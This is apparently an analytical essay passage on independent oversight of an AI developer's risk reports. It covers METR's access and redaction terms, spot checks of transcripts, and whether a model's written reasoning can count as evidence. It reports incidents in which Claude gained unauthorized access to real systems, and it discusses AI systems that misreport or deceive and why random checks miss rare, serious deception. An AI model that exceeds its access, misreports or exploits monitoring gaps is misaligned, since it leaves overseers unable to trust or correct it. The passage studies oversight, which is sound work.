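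In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

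Readers of the public report were therefore likely to overrate the monitoring. This does not show that Anthropic withheld the examples to create that impression. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. When a sender has such reasons for silence, readers cannot assume the worst about everything missing, just as they cannot when the sender may have no evidence.

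Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The power to veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the public might never learn of a less favorable review that was vetoed. The reviewers also had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own evidence, just as the mediator in Corrao and Dai's model has to rely on what the sender reports.

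Terms announced in October 2026 address both problems. Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic may still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

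Readers of the first results still have to take much on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers know from the redaction notice that this evidence exists, which removes the doubt that stops unraveling in Dye's model, but they can't tell from the notice whether the evidence is favourable. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, a reason that could apply to favourable or unfavourable evidence.

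The public therefore has to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, and METR has interests of its own. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written before the new terms appeared, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties.

METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic counts somewhat against the charge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, published disagreements don't reveal what a reviewer chose to leave out, and a sound review of the company's risk claims doesn't guarantee that its model will answer a particular user honestly.

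### Spot checks and the model's reasoning

A developer or an outsider can also examine samples of what AI systems have done. These checks deter false reports only if they catch enough of them, and the detection rate needed depends on the sender's preferences. As in the lie-detection models, a small chance of exposure may be enough to deter a mildly biased adviser, but it may take a large one to deter an AI system that favors the same decision whatever the facts.

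Checkers can also miss rare events when their search leaves out some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search found three incidents but omitted a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic identified that set only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

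If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the four. Random checks are therefore better for catching frequent misreporting than rare, serious deception. Using Claude as the reviewer makes a search of this size practical, but the result then depends partly on another model's reports.

The kind of record matters as well as the number of checks. In Shin's study, nine people who read only the models' text failed, by majority vote, to recognize any of 15 sessions in which a model had followed instructions. Automatic scoring of the logs, which record each tool the model used, was at least 95 percent accurate. Shin concludes that text alone cannot reliably reveal such behaviour. This is true when the text contains no trace of the behaviour, but a user can sometimes create one. Shin's benchmark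 plants errors in the files, which a model should be able to report if it has read the files properly.

A model's written reasoning falls between a log and an ordinary message. If training doesn't reward or penalize it, the reasoning may reveal considerations that the final answer leaves out, and so serve as partial disclosure. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, training can shape it just as it shapes the answer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights the August report's account of how training had exposed models' reasoning to this pressure. The same caution applies to measurements of a model's internal activity if developers train against them. A developer that wants outsiders to treat either the reasoning or the measurements as evidence would have to keep them out of the training signal and let someone verify that it had done so.
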